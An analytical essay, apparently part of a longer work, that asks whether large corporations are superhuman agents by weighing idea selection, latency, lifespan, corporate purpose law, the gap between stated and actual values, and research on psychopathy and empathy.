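When a group can't divide a problem, it can still have everyone try to solve the whole problem and keep the best attempt. In Miles's simple model of this, each person has one idea and the team uses the best one. The quality of ideas follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, so about two-thirds of ideas score between 80 and 120.

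With two people, the expected score of the better idea is 100 + 20/√π, or about 111. For a team of any size *n*, the chance that every idea falls below a given score is the chance that one idea does, raised to the power *n*. The expected best score follows from that:

| People | Expected score of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 111 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |

Miles gives lower figures in the video: 107 for two people, about 125 for a hundred and about 135 for a thousand. These are close to what a standard deviation of 11 would give, not the 20 he announced, so either his simulation used a narrower spread or he misread his graph.

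The error doesn't affect his conclusion that extra people help less and less. Going from one person to a hundred adds 50 points to the expected best score, and the next nine hundred people add only 15. Asking seven billion people would raise it to about 228. The team of a thousand is still superhuman in a real sense, because its best idea scores above 152 ninety-nine times in a hundred, while an individual's idea does so about once in two hundred attempts. But some person in the team could have had each of its ideas alone.

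Miles thinks even this overstates what real firms can do, for two reasons. One is that colleagues' ideas are correlated, because they often have the same training, read the same reports and learn what their boss likes to hear. Suppose half of the variation in quality is common to everybody, so that on a bad day everyone's ideas are worse. The best of a thousand people's ideas would then score about 146 on average, roughly the same as the best from 55 people thinking independently.

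The other reason is that someone has to recognise the best idea. If the manager who chooses can't tell good ideas from bad, her choice is no better than a random one, and the expected score goes back to 100. A more typical manager has some judgment but makes mistakes. If her errors are about as large as the differences between ideas (a standard deviation of 20), the expected score of the idea she picks from a thousand independent ones is again about 146. If the ideas are also correlated, it falls to about 126, which six or seven independent people with a perfect judge could match. The sizes of these two effects are invented, and real ones will vary between firms, but even moderate effects can waste most of the benefit of a large staff.

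Miles's example of an idea that nobody would have picked is a move the program AlphaGo played in the 2016 match in which it beat the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to a human commentator but proved to be very strong. Miles argues that if an employee of a Go-playing company had suggested it, the company's experts would almost certainly have turned it down. The judgment of the people who decide therefore limits how good a firm's strategy can be, however many people make suggestions.

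A firm can partly escape this limit by testing. A supermarket chain doesn't need a brilliant judge of shop layouts if it can try ten layouts in ten shops and compare the takings. Testing is easy when failures are cheap and results come quickly. Miles points out that a rocket explosion is also a clear test, but an expensive one, and predicting it from the blueprints would take nearly the same skills as designing a better rocket.

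### Fast in bulk, slow to react

A large firm can do more work in a morning than one person could in a lifetime, yet Stross is also right to call corporations slow. Engineers distinguish throughput, the amount of work a system completes in a given time, from latency, the time any one item takes to pass through it. A van full of hard drives has enormous throughput, but the first file doesn't arrive until the van does. Miles thinks firms are like this. A newspaper with a hundred reporters can cover a hundred stories by the evening, but it can't interview one witness a hundred times faster than a single reporter could.

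Only part of most jobs can be divided among many people. A product recall, for example, might take one person a hundred days. Ninety of those days are phone calls to shops, which any number of people can share. The other ten are steps that have to happen in order, because the laboratory can't test a sample before it arrives and the lawyers can't draft the warning before they have the result. Ninety people could finish the recall in eleven days, but even nine thousand would need at least ten.

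Firms also add delays of their own. A shopkeeper who learns that a toy is dangerous can take it off the shelf within a minute. In a chain of two thousand shops, the employee who learns this may have to persuade a manager, who has to persuade someone at head office, who has to call a meeting. But once the order goes out, all two thousand shops can remove the toy by the next morning. Miles thinks firms are controllable in large part because they react slowly enough that even governments can sometimes deal with them in time.

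### Noticing and correcting mistakes

A very intelligent agent ought to be hard to correct. Arbital's checklist includes two standards of this kind, which Yudkowsky calls efficiency. Roughly, an agent's beliefs are efficient if nobody can reliably tell in which direction they are wrong, and its strategy is efficient if nobody can reliably find a better way to reach its goals. He thinks large companies' share prices meet the standard for beliefs, but the companies themselves don't. When a company announces a foolish takeover, its share price often falls at once because investors can see the board's mistake. He also thinks a person can often find a better strategy for a corporation than the one it is following.

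Some firms have tried to improve their beliefs with internal prediction markets. Suppose that Acme's employees can trade tickets that pay £1 if the Polish factory opens by June. If the tickets sell for 20p, the staff collectively put the chance at about one in five, regardless of what the project director has told the board. This would help with the small hints that get lost in hierarchies, since an employee who has noticed something can buy or sell a ticket without convincing her manager. Yudkowsky observes that extremely few firms have such markets, and he suspects that the results embarrass overconfident managers. He takes this as a sign that firms have little interest in becoming better thinkers. They also have little power to do so, because most of a firm's thinking takes place in human brains, which it can't redesign. He says that attempts to improve a firm's thinking with new procedures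 tend to create bureaucracy that slows the company down.

One commenter under *The UFAI among us* held that a corporation, unlike a program, can't rapidly improve its own intelligence. Another replied that firms do change how they work, and even how they go about changing, but only over decades. This commenter argued that a present-day firm sent back to the 1950s would rapidly outmanoeuvre its rivals, even with 1950s technology. That seems plausible, but it doesn't show that firms improve their own intelligence, because much of what a modern firm knows about management came from business schools, consultants, competitors and new recruits. Its present-day rivals have learned the same things, so the firm is no further ahead of them than before.

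A firm can still be hard to outwit. Yudkowsky grants that firms have most of the abilities of the people in them, including understanding others well enough to deceive them. But other firms, governments and the public are also made up of people, who think just as fast. He adds that some of the pressure on a firm acts directly on its managers, because a chief executive who breaks the law for the company may go to prison.

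### How long firms last

The remaining superhuman quality people often ascribe to firms is long life. Kuipers calls them "potentially immortal", since they aren't limited to a human lifespan. He sees this as an economic advantage, because compound interest becomes powerful only after several decades. At 5% a year, money grows to about two and a half times its original value in twenty years and to almost nineteen times in sixty.

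Stross said in his talk that the lifespan of a typical company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, has fallen from sixty years in the 1950s to under twenty today. If so, the typical large firm is not long-lived by human standards, since a career from age 22 to 65 lasts more than twice as long.

Stross cited no source for these figures. The figure for today's companies can't be an observed lifespan, because those companies still exist. Someone must have estimated it, perhaps from the companies' ages or from how quickly they leave the index. But a firm may leave the index because it has shrunk, and then carry on for another fifty years. The figures also cover only very large listed companies, so we can't infer from them how long a small business such as a family bakery lasts.

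Stross attributes the decline mainly to what he calls predation, in which companies buy one another. Kuipers notes that firms can split, merge and own one another in ways that have no human equivalent. When one chemical company takes over another, the factory may open on Monday with the same workers and customers but a new sign. Whether the old firm has died depends on what we count as the firm. Its legal personality may have ended, or may continue under a new owner. Its debts usually pass to the buyer or stay with the subsidiary. The policies and habits that made it an agent with its own goals may be gone within a year.

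The law lets a firm outlive everyone in it, and some firms do, but the figures are no reason to expect that a typical firm will. But even within twenty years, the people who wrote a firm's motto can leave while the motto remains.

### A weak superhuman agent

A large firm can accurately be called a weak superhuman agent if "weak" means that its advantage is limited to certain kinds of task, and not just that the advantage is small. The firm does better than any individual at work that people can divide up and recombine, and at problems where many attempts help and a good answer is easy to recognise. When a judgment can't be divided up, the firm does about as well as the people who make it, and sometimes worse. It also usually takes longer than a person to change course.

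A large firm is superhuman at work that can be divided among many people, and such work includes a great deal of what one party can do to another. This gives more reason to worry about a firm's character than about that of a calculator, which, as Miles says, is superhuman at arithmetic. Selling a drug in forty countries, collecting data on a billion people, fighting six hundred lawsuits and lobbying every member of a parliament are all jobs for many people at once. Stross gives the example of the car industry. Mass motoring needed fuel stations, suitable town planning and laws against jaywalking, and car companies paid lobbyists to get laws that favoured the car, which no single motorist could have done, however clever.

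Deciding whether to sell the drug at all is a different kind of task, because someone has to consider the whole situation, including the harm to people who have no part in the decision. Hiring two thousand more employees increases the consequences of that judgment without making it wiser. A pharmacist with poor judgment can harm the customers of one shop, while a drug company whose directors have equally poor judgment can harm patients in forty countries before anyone acts to stop it.

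## What a firm values, and how one could tell

A drug company may say on its website that patients come first. This stated value is poor evidence of the operative goals behind its decisions, because a company that cared only about money would have good reason to say the same. Most of the company's behaviour is poor evidence too, because what is good for patients is usually good for sales. It might test its pills carefully, for example, because it fears lawsuits or because it cares whether people get hurt.

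We learn more about a firm's values from cases in which acting on a stated value would cost it money and nobody outside would find out if it didn't. Volkswagen's diesel cars are an example. MIT Sloan Management Review's *When It Comes to Culture, Does Your Company Walk the Talk?* lists Volkswagen among the companies that had ethics or integrity as a core value in the years before a scandal. Yet Volkswagen had programmed the cars to detect official emissions tests and run cleaner during them than on the road.

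Failing such a test once doesn't prove that a value counts for nothing. Acme, the imaginary chemical maker, might keep its environmental commitment at a cost of £1 million and drop it at a cost of £50 million, so the test measures how much a firm will give up for a value. It also matters whether the misconduct was the firm's. If a salesman lies to customers against orders, and his managers sack him when they find out, the lie is weak evidence about the firm. If they set him a target he could reach only by lying, and then promote him, honesty is not among the firm's operative goals, even if it is in the code of conduct.

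Many people would skip the test because they think they already know that firms maximise profit. Some say the law obliges firms to do so, and others say competition does.

### The law of corporate purpose

The case usually cited for the legal claim is *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919), a Michigan Supreme Court decision about dividends. In the year to July 1916 the Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million, and it had more than $50 million in cash. It had paid $41 million in special dividends over the previous few years. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, now wanted to pay only the regular dividend of $1.2 million a year and put the rest back into the business. He told the newspapers that his ambition was "to employ still more men" and help them build up their lives and homes. The company also cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although the court noted that it had never been able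 to make enough cars to meet demand. John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued.

Kuipers quotes the court's statement that a business corporation exists "primarily for the profit of the stockholders" and that directors may choose the means to that end but not change the end. The court made the company pay a special dividend but allowed Ford to build his new factory, according to the business blog Innov8social (2011).

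Lawyers still disagree about what the case proves. The law professor Lynn Stout classed the passage about profit as dicta, which are remarks that a court's decision doesn't depend on and that don't bind later courts. In *Dodge v. Ford and the Proper Purpose of a Corporation* (Stout and Macey, 2008), she says that no modern jurisdiction follows the rule that directors should maximise shareholders' wealth. *Why We Should Keep Teaching Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (Bainbridge, 2022) defends the case against her. In *Delaware Law Requires Directors to Manage the Corporation for the Benefit of its Stockholders*, Miller (2023) thinks it absurd to deny that directors have this duty in Delaware, and says that the state's Supreme Court settled the question long ago in *Unocal*. But Kuipers cites *Unocal* for the opposite tendency, because the court there let a board resisting a takeover consider employees,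 customers, creditors and the community.

The business judgment rule makes this dispute matter less in practice. Courts presume that directors act in the firm's best interests, and anyone who objects has to show otherwise. A board that wants to treat its staff generously need only say that contented staff work better. Kuipers suggests that a company with a lot of farmland or coastal property could easily justify spending money on climate change. The main exception he describes comes from the *Revlon* case of 1986. Once the sale of a company is inevitable, the board has to get shareholders the best price and cannot weigh anyone else's interests against it.

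Directors can face legal trouble if they openly stop serving shareholders' interests. The standard modern example is craigslist, a website for classified advertisements. In *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, the judge, Chandler (2010), describes a firm with about 34 employees that published nearly all its advertisements free and was still the most used site of its kind in the United States. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the shares, and the auction company eBay owned 28.4%. When eBay launched a competing site, the two men adopted three measures, partly to stop eBay from buying more shares or freely selling those it had. Chandler cancelled two of them. He held that directors who choose the for-profit form must act "to promote the value of the corporation for the benefit of its stockholders".

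But eBay had challenged only those three measures, and craigslist could go on publishing free advertisements. An earlier shareholder, Phillip Knowlton, had demanded from 2002 that the site charge for more of them. Newmark and Buckmaster resisted, and the law that supposedly compels firms to maximise profit was little help to Knowlton. He eventually sold his shares to eBay.

Legal doctrine does affect what firms *say* about their motives. A board that wants to be kind has a reason to call its kindness an investment, in case a shareholder sues. Customers like kindness, so a board that wants to make money has the opposite incentive. Henry Ford may have presented a profitable plan as kindness. Roe (2021), in *Dodge v. Ford*, argues that he was trying to strengthen a monopoly by spending on his workforce and on a factory that made more of its own materials, and that announcing this would have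 endangered the plan. Others suspect that he wanted to deny the Dodge brothers the cash to run their own car company. Either motive, or a wish to help his workers, would have led him to cut the dividend.

### Owners, managers and departments

Milton Friedman's 1970 essay "The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits" is an argument about how managers *should* behave, though people often cite it as a description of how firms do behave. Friedman held that managers work for the owners, who generally want to make as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom, so a manager who spends the firm's money on social causes is spending other people's money without asking them. He allowed that a firm may pay for a local park because it helps with recruitment, but thought it hypocritical to call this social responsibility. His argument would have been unnecessary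 if every firm had already been maximising profit. Stout (2013), in *The Dumbest Business Idea Ever*, likewise describes the doctrine that firms should serve shareholders as a consensus that had formed in British and American business by the end of the twentieth century, long after firms first existed.

Managers also have interests of their own. Suppose a chief executive owns 1% of her company and spends £1 million of its money on a private jet that earns it nothing. She loses only £10,000 as a shareholder, and she gets the use of the jet. Jensen and Meckling used this conflict of interest to explain luxurious offices. Shareholders can watch her more closely or pay her in shares, but both cost money, so it isn't worth their while to prevent all such waste. A firm may therefore fall well short of maximising profit without benefiting its customers.

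Friedman assumes that the firm has one goal. Richard Cyert and James March denied this in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963). They described a firm as a coalition of people who want different things and never fully settle their differences. At Acme, the sales department wants full warehouses so that no customer has to wait, the finance department wants empty ones because stock ties up money, and the factory staff want to make the same chemical all month. According to Cyert and March, firms cope by looking for results that are good enough for each goal rather than the best for any one, and by attending to different goals at different times. Acme might build up its stock after a customer complains and reduce it after the finance department complains. In good years, firms also have slack, which is more money than they need to keep everyone in the coalition content, so nobody has to decide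 whose goal comes first.

This makes a firm less coherent than the agents in List and Pettit's theory, but it may still be an agent, since most people are similarly inconsistent. It also affects how we test for a firm's values. We learn little about how much Acme values the safety department's requests or the shareholders' dividend in a prosperous year, when it can afford both, and more in a year when it can pay for only one.

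### Profit-seeking that nobody chose

Competition can make firms behave as though they wanted profit even if none of them has decided to pursue it. A town might have a hundred bakeries, each of which makes a profit of 4p on a loaf if it uses ordinary flour. Fifty use flour from farms that look after the soil, which adds 6p to the cost of a loaf, and customers can't taste the difference. Those fifty lose 2p on every loaf and eventually close. The owners of the other fifty may never have thought about soil, and some buy ordinary flour only because their parents did. New bakers copy whoever is still in business. Ten years later, every bakery in town puts profit before soil, although hardly anyone made that choice.

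Kuipers says that Darwinian evolution ensures that surviving corporations are focused on accumulating and protecting wealth. But "ensures" is too strong, because selection removes firms that make losses, not firms that make less than they could. A bakery can spend 3p of its 4p profit on slightly better flour and survive. The analogy with biology is also loose. *The UFAI among us* concedes in its comments that a successful corporation can grow instead of reproducing, and corporations take ideas freely from unrelated firms.

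How much room a firm has for other aims therefore depends on its margins. In the year before the price cut, Ford made about $127 of profit on each car sold. It could take $80 off the price and still make money, whereas an ordinary bakery would lose money if it cut its prices by the same proportion. The court in the eBay case called it mysterious that craigslist stayed dominant without much effort to maximise its profits, but its dominance is also part of the reason it could do without that effort.

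Investors also apply pressure. If the bakery with the better flour is publicly traded, a buyer who plans to switch to the cheap flour can offer more for its shares than they are worth under the present management, and the shareholders may well accept. Newmark and Buckmaster could refuse because they held a majority of the shares, and Google's founders sold shares to the public but kept most of the votes with insiders. In such firms it is harder to say whether an unprofitable value belongs to the firm or to the two or three people who control it. Besides, a firm that faces little competition can spend the money on a jet instead of cleaner flour.

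### Money for Joe and money for Apple

If a firm can have a goal that nobody chose, that goal may not be a copy of anyone's. *The UFAI among us* supports this with an argument about the word "me". Joe, the post's imaginary Apple employee, wants more money, as Apple does, but his goal is "more money for *me*", and "me" is an indexical, a word whose reference depends on who is using it. If Joe had managed to give Apple his own goal, he would have made sure that "me" still meant Joe, and Apple would now be trying to enrich him. It would also be giving money to Amnesty International, because Joe thinks that a better cause than Apple. Since Apple enriches itself instead, the post concludes that Joe did not consciously direct the process.

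This is a sound argument about Joe, but ordinary employees were never the most likely source of Apple's goals. One commenter mentions that some people see American executives' pay as evidence that a few insiders *have* got firms to replace "me" with their names. Another replies that the owners set the goal, and that employees, like customers, influence what Apple does but don't decide its purpose. Someone who bought Apple shares for her retirement has a fair objection if the managers later decide to give the profits away. A third commenter says that corporations were built to make money because the people who built them wanted money, paid out as wages or dividends, and that corporations would want cheese if those people had wanted cheese.

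The cheese reply seems right about where the goal came from. Someone who sets up a pension fund tells its manager to increase the *fund* because she wants the money herself later. It makes sense to design a thing to acquire wealth for itself if its wealth will eventually be yours. So the indexical argument doesn't show that the firm's goal arose independently of human beings.

But the origin of a goal doesn't settle whether the firm still serves the people who gave it that goal. To test that, we need a case in which the firm's wealth and its owners' wealth diverge. In the comments, the post's author accepts a test of this sort, agreeing that if Apple made a great deal of money and none of it reached the people who nominally influence its decisions, that would be evidence that Apple had the goal independently of them. The dispute over Ford's cash pile doesn't meet this test because it was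 between owners, and the majority owner was the one who wanted to keep the cash. At craigslist the mismatch ran the other way. The firm showed little interest in extra revenue, yet Newmark and Buckmaster received $8 million each when eBay bought its stake. They evidently wanted some money for themselves, but they did not make craigslist want it in the way that Apple does.

### Published values and employees' accounts

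Outsiders usually can't see what a firm does when nobody is watching, so researchers have asked the people inside. Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2013), in *The Value of Corporate Culture*, began with the websites of the S&P 500 companies in 2011. They found that 85% had a section on corporate values. Innovation was the most popular value, advertised by 80% of the companies, and 70% advertised integrity. They then compared advertised values with four measures of success: profitability, stock-market valuation, customer satisfaction and how often the company faced class actions. Only customer satisfaction was higher at firms that advertised integrity. Perhaps firms advertise values for customers to read, or perhaps, as Guiso and colleagues also suggest, many firms would advertise these values whether or not they held them.

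For a better measure, Guiso and colleagues used surveys from the Great Place to Work Institute, which ranks American employers. Their sample had 679 firms and about 410,000 full-time employees, who rated statements such as "Management's actions match its words" from 1 to 5. Among the publicly traded firms, those that scored one standard deviation higher on integrity had a stock-market valuation, relative to their assets, that was 0.19 standard deviations higher. Their profitability was 0.09 standard deviations higher, so both differences were modest. Well-paid employees may rate everything highly, so the researchers adjusted for answers that should have little to do with integrity, such as whether the workplace is physically safe, and the connection remained. This doesn't necessarily mean that integrity causes success, because a prosperous firm can more easily keep its word. Firms also apply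 to be in the ranking, so the worst employers are probably missing.

In an earlier draft, Guiso and colleagues reported no correlation between the values that firms advertise and those that their employees, or even their managers, share.

MIT Sloan Management Review later published a similar comparison on a larger scale. Its researchers collected the official values of more than 500 large organisations and compared them with 1.2 million reviews on Glassdoor, a website where employees rate their employers. They divided each firm's weight equally among its official values, so each value counted for 25% at a firm with four and 5% at a firm with twenty. They assumed that a firm with a longer list was less committed to each value on it. They scored actual behaviour by the share of favourable comments among the reviews that discussed a value, and compared each firm with others in its industry.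 The correlation between official weight and behaviour score was very weak for all nine values, and negative for four of them (collaboration, customer orientation, execution and diversity).

People who post reviews are not a random sample of employees, and one who praises her company's integrity may never have seen it lose money by being honest. Some of the missing correlation could also have an innocent explanation. If firms tend to advertise a virtue they have recently lacked, even a sincere list of values could come with bad reviews. The article quotes Deutsche Bank, for example, on how its values would help restore the trust it had lost in the financial crisis. Still, a reader learns almost nothing about a company's honesty from finding "integrity" on its website.

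Firms may still have values. Employees' answers differ from firm to firm, and Guiso and colleagues explain why a profitable firm might need a goal other than profit. Suppose a company wants a reputation for excellent service. An employee who cuts a small corner probably won't be caught, and the reputation won't suffer for years, so if she weighs each case separately, she will cut the corner. The company does better if she refuses to trade good service for profit at all. Guiso and colleagues describe such a value as a commitment not to engage in economic calculation. A firm may therefore adopt honesty because it is profitable and end up with employees who are honest without considering profit.

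The arrangement seems harder to maintain in publicly traded companies, which scored 0.21 standard deviations lower on integrity than similar private ones. Guiso and colleagues suspect that investors notice what a firm loses by keeping its word before they notice what it gains, so a chief executive who watches the share price will do too little to maintain integrity. Venture-backed firms showed no such difference. The study mostly compares different firms rather than the same firm before and after it went public, so we can't tell from it what happened to any particular motto. Still, the result is a reason to be curious about a motto that a company announces to its new shareholders.

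### Corporate sincerity

To ask whether Google or Deutsche Bank means what it says, we need an account of what sincerity would be for a firm. *Corporate Sincerity* (Rozeboom, 2025) proposes two conditions. The firm has to say or do something that it intends people to understand as expressing a valuing attitude, such as respect or care, and that attitude has to guide what it says or does. On this account, a statement can be true and still insincere. For example, Acme may treat its workers well, but if its marketing department praises Acme's kindness only because a survey found that kindness sells, the advertisement is insincere and is accurate only by luck.

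The second condition needs an explanation of how an attitude could work in a firm. In *Corporate Moral Credit*, Rozeboom argues that attitudes affect which reasons an agent considers in practical reasoning, which it sets aside and how much weight it gives the rest. He imagines a company whose managers must consult its contractors before making any policy that affects their private lives, such as one on social media posts. The managers must leave room for the contractors' own decisions and may not ignore their views without very strong reasons. If the staff reliably follow this rule, the company takes contractors' choices into account in much the way someone who respected them would. The chief executive may like the rule because he thinks it encourages innovation, the finance director because it reduces staff turnover, and everybody else because their bonuses depend on following it.

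A company like this may respect its contractors, or it may merely have found a cheap way to keep them. The difference would show when the rule no longer saved money. Suppose the finance director learns that replacing contractors now costs almost nothing. If the company drops the rule as a result, it was only saving money. If managers keep applying the rule because that is how the company makes such decisions, then respect has some influence of its own, even though it began as a way to save money.

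Real firms give mixed evidence of their values. Starbucks lobbied the US Senate for a bill to protect same-sex marriage, but it also sells expensive coloured drinks for Pride Month, and critics accuse it of neglecting its part-time gay and transgender employees. Hobby Lobby, a craft-shop chain, asked for an exemption from paying for certain contraceptives under its employees' health insurance, on the grounds that it follows Biblical principles. Its defenders pointed out that it closes every shop on Sundays, which must cost it a good deal. Its critics pointed to antiquities it had smuggled out of Iraq, contrary to the Biblical principle against theft. Every customer can see that the shops are closed, whereas the smuggling was secret, so the smuggling is better evidence of how the company behaves when it thinks nobody is looking. But the smuggling is evidence about theft, and Hobby Lobby could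 have been sincere about Sundays and contraceptives while being insincere in its broader claim to follow Biblical principles.

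## Does being moral require empathy?

Rozeboom's imaginary company respects its contractors because its managers reliably follow a rule, and they don't need to feel anything for the contractors. A sceptic will say this only imitates respect, because real moral commitment depends on empathy. This claim about empathy is the fourth premise of the argument about corporate promises, and we should first ask whether it is true of humans.

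### A nurse, a needle and a promise

Suppose Priya, a nurse, promises a six-year-old boy that she will numb his arm with cream before an injection, then forgets to. As she picks up the needle, he goes quiet and grips the chair. If Priya works out that he is frightened, she is using cognitive empathy. If her own stomach tightens, that is affective empathy. If she puts the needle down and fetches the cream because that will be better for him, she is showing concern. If she goes ahead without the cream and feels bad that evening about breaking her word, that is guilt.

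These can occur separately. A nurse might work out that the boy is frightened just so she can decide whether she needs a colleague to hold him down. She might feel his fear so strongly that she rushes the injection to end her own discomfort. After ten thousand injections, she might feel nothing but still fetch the cream for his sake. If another nurse had made the promise and broken it, Priya might feel sorry for the boy without feeling guilty.

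Some clinical conditions also seem to impair one kind of empathy more than another. Blair (2005), a psychologist who studies psychopathy, argues that psychopaths have clear difficulties with a specific form of emotional empathy but show no sign of difficulty with cognitive empathy. He thinks autistic people have difficulties with cognitive empathy and, less clearly, with emotional empathy.

Empathy could matter to morality because it helps people notice that something is morally at stake, because it moves them to act, or because it makes it fair to blame them when they don't. Priya could notice and act without empathy. A checklist beside the needles would remind her of the cream, and she might fetch it to keep her word or to avoid a complaint. But a checklist covers only what its writers foresaw, and someone had to notice that injections frighten children before writing it. Fear of a complaint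 also won't move her when nobody is likely to complain.

### What psychopaths know about right and wrong

Psychopathy is the usual test case. Its traits include charm, dishonesty and impulsiveness as well as a lack of empathy and guilt. *Neurobiological basis of psychopathy* sets out Blair's account of why the lack of empathy should affect moral learning. Most children who hit someone find the victim's distress unpleasant, and so come to think of hitting as bad. A child who isn't bothered by other people's distress doesn't learn this. He can still learn that hitting is against the rules, but he may not see how it differs from talking in class, which is also against the rules.

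Blair tested this idea in 1995 with a task that psychologists had designed for children. The philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* (2013) that children as young as three will say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it, but that pulling someone's hair is wrong whatever the teacher says. Blair asked ten psychopathic offenders and ten others questions of this kind, and the psychopaths did not reliably distinguish the two kinds of wrong.

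The psychopaths made the opposite mistake from what we would expect, though. If they had thought that hitting was only against the rules, they should have said that a teacher could permit it. Instead they tended to say that nothing on the list was acceptable, even with permission. Blair suggested that they were trying to look reformed in the hope of early release. Levy mentions another possibility, that psychopaths regard every rule as a moral one.

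Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, gave 109 prisoners a list of wrongs and had them identify which would be wrong even if no rule forbade them. They removed the incentive to look reformed by telling the prisoners that half the list belonged in that category. A prisoner's total psychopathy score did not predict how accurately he sorted the list.

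Levy objects that Blair had asked the men what they thought, whereas the new task in effect asked them to predict what most people think. Someone can do that without sharing the view, as an atheist can with the rules of a religion. Knowing how many wrongs belong in each group also makes it easier for an intelligent person to guess correctly. Levy reports that intelligence explained 54% of the variation in the answers, and that prisoners with higher scores on the emotional part of the psychopathy test did do worse.

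These objections are good, but they don't strengthen the original finding, which depends on ten psychopaths who erred in an unexpected direction. Aharoni and colleagues also concluded only that there are not enough data to infer that psychopaths can't know what is wrong, which is a weaker claim than saying that psychopaths know it as well as everyone else.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with a total of 4,376 participants. Some of the studies used dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a train that would otherwise kill five people. Others asked participants to rank reasons for and against actions such as stealing a drug to save one's dying wife, and participants scored low if they favoured reasons like staying out of prison. The overall correlation between psychopathy and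 abnormal judgment was 0.14, so psychopathy explained about 2% of the variation.

Even that correlation may be too high, because it was 0.18 in published studies and only 0.03 in unpublished ones, though this difference could be due to chance. In the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues also counted sacrificing one person to save several as abnormal, but many moral philosophers would make the same choice. In their separate analysis of six studies on which considerations people treat as relevant to right and wrong, more psychopathic people gave less weight to harm (a correlation of −0.26), but also somewhat less to fairness, purity and authority.

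A total psychopathy score is a poor measure of empathy. Most studies of prisoners use a checklist by the psychologist Robert Hare, which has twenty items worth up to two points each, and only one of them is a callous lack of empathy. According to the University of Toronto's *Outdated understanding of psychopathy impairs treatment, contributes to stigma*, an average person scores 5 or 6, and people who score 25, 30 or more are diagnosed with psychopathy. Someone can therefore be diagnosed while scoring zero for lack of empathy. *Rational, emotional, or both?* reports that the checklist's four groups of traits have contrasting links with moral decisions, which may be why studies of total scores disagree. The philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen disputes Hare's claim that psychopaths can't understand basic moral norms. A Marshall Project article (2025) about his book describes his doubts about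 the diagnosis itself.

*An examination of psychopathy's relationship with two indices of moral judgment* (Marshall, Watts and colleagues, 2017) looked at psychopathic traits separately in 191 American students. Coldheartedness, one of the traits the paper associated with an absence of empathy, had no reliable connection with the students' moral judgments. But students with selfish, uncaring and manipulative attitudes tended to rely less on moral principle in their reasoning (a correlation of −0.29). This suggests that concern matters more to moral reasoning than affective empathy does. However, the students were probably much less psychopathic than prisoners, and the larger analysis already included their results, so this study doesn't independently confirm that analysis.

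Blair's theory has more support when researchers ask about distress. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* separates judgments about frightening people from judgments about injuring them, and reports that psychopathy affects judgments about causing fear. Its explanation is that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which someone can apply without responding to anyone's distress. So people with little affective empathy can usually tell which acts others regard as seriously wrong, but they may see less wrong in frightening someone.

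### Knowing and not caring

If psychopaths mostly know right from wrong, their behaviour needs another explanation. Young, Koenigs and colleagues (2012) write of a "puzzling dissociation" that others have seen between normal moral knowledge and abnormally immoral behaviour. Marshall and colleagues suggest that perhaps the simplest explanation is that psychopaths understand morality but don't care about it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, found a similar pattern in 102 French students, whose psychopathic traits affected what they said they would do but not what they judged acceptable. But indifference may be only part of the explanation. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes an American online study suggesting that people high in psychopathy differ both in their own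 standards and in their understanding of society's.

A lack of empathy also can't explain why psychopaths neglect their own futures, though it might explain why they rob other people. *Are Corporations Like Psychopaths?* (Schwenkenbecher, 2024) quotes Levy (2007), who wrote that psychopaths commit crimes when they are very likely to get caught, and risk the proceeds of a large haul for a small gain. Levy also mentions a prisoner who planned to work as a surgeon, an architect, a pilot and a chef, though he wasn't qualified for any of these jobs.

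The philosopher Jeanette Kennett therefore thinks psychopaths' deeper failure is one of reason. According to Schwenkenbecher, she finds in them a "complete indifference to standards of consistency and coherence". Kennett argues that someone who neither notices nor minds when his actions undermine a value he claims to hold doesn't really hold that value. Keeping promises requires this kind of consistency. A man who promises to repay a loan on Friday but spends the money on Thursday has undermined his promise, even if he felt warmly towards the lender all week.

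In "Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency" (2002), Kennett also argued that some autistic people have difficulties with empathy but are still conscientious, because they care about acting on reasons and following rules consistently. Blair's distinction weakens this example. If autistic people mainly have trouble working out what others feel, they may be as upset as anyone by another person's distress once they know about it. Their example would then be good evidence that a person can be moral with poor cognitive empathy, but would show little about whether morality requires affective empathy.

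In 1785, Immanuel Kant imagined a better case, a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering, but who helps them because he thinks it is his duty. We can't learn how common such people are from research on psychopathy, because people score points on the checklist for irresponsibility and crime. Someone who feels very little but always keeps his promises would get a low score, and he probably wouldn't be in prison for a researcher to test.

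Poor empathy and poor reasoning may also have a common cause. Schwenkenbecher cites the neuroscientists Arielle Baskin-Sommers and Inti Brazil, who describe a bottleneck in psychopaths' attention. Psychopaths are better than other people at ignoring distractions during a simple task, but worse at combining several kinds of information. A robber who focuses only on the wallet may miss both the victim's terror and a security camera.

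### Whether we should blame people who lack empathy

We can distrust, sue or imprison someone without blaming him in the full sense. Blame usually involves reactive attitudes such as resentment, indignation and guilt, through which people hold themselves and one another responsible. Some philosophers think psychopaths deserve less blame. According to Schwenkenbecher, Ishtiyaque Haji holds that emotional insensitivity can reduce or remove a person's ability to perceive what matters morally. Someone who can't perceive a moral reason can't respond to it, so on Haji's view he is less responsible for ignoring it.

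Levy grants that psychopaths know the rules, but he argues that this isn't enough for full blame. He compares a psychopath to an anthropologist living in a foreign community, who can tell which rules people there take most seriously but doesn't regard them as binding on her. Suppose the community requires everyone to help catch an escaped slave. Levy thinks we should excuse a psychopath who lives there and doesn't join in, because he is breaking a local rule that means nothing to him. From the psychopath's point of view, assaulting someone is the same kind of case, so Levy concludes that the psychopath's ignorance seems to excuse the assault too.

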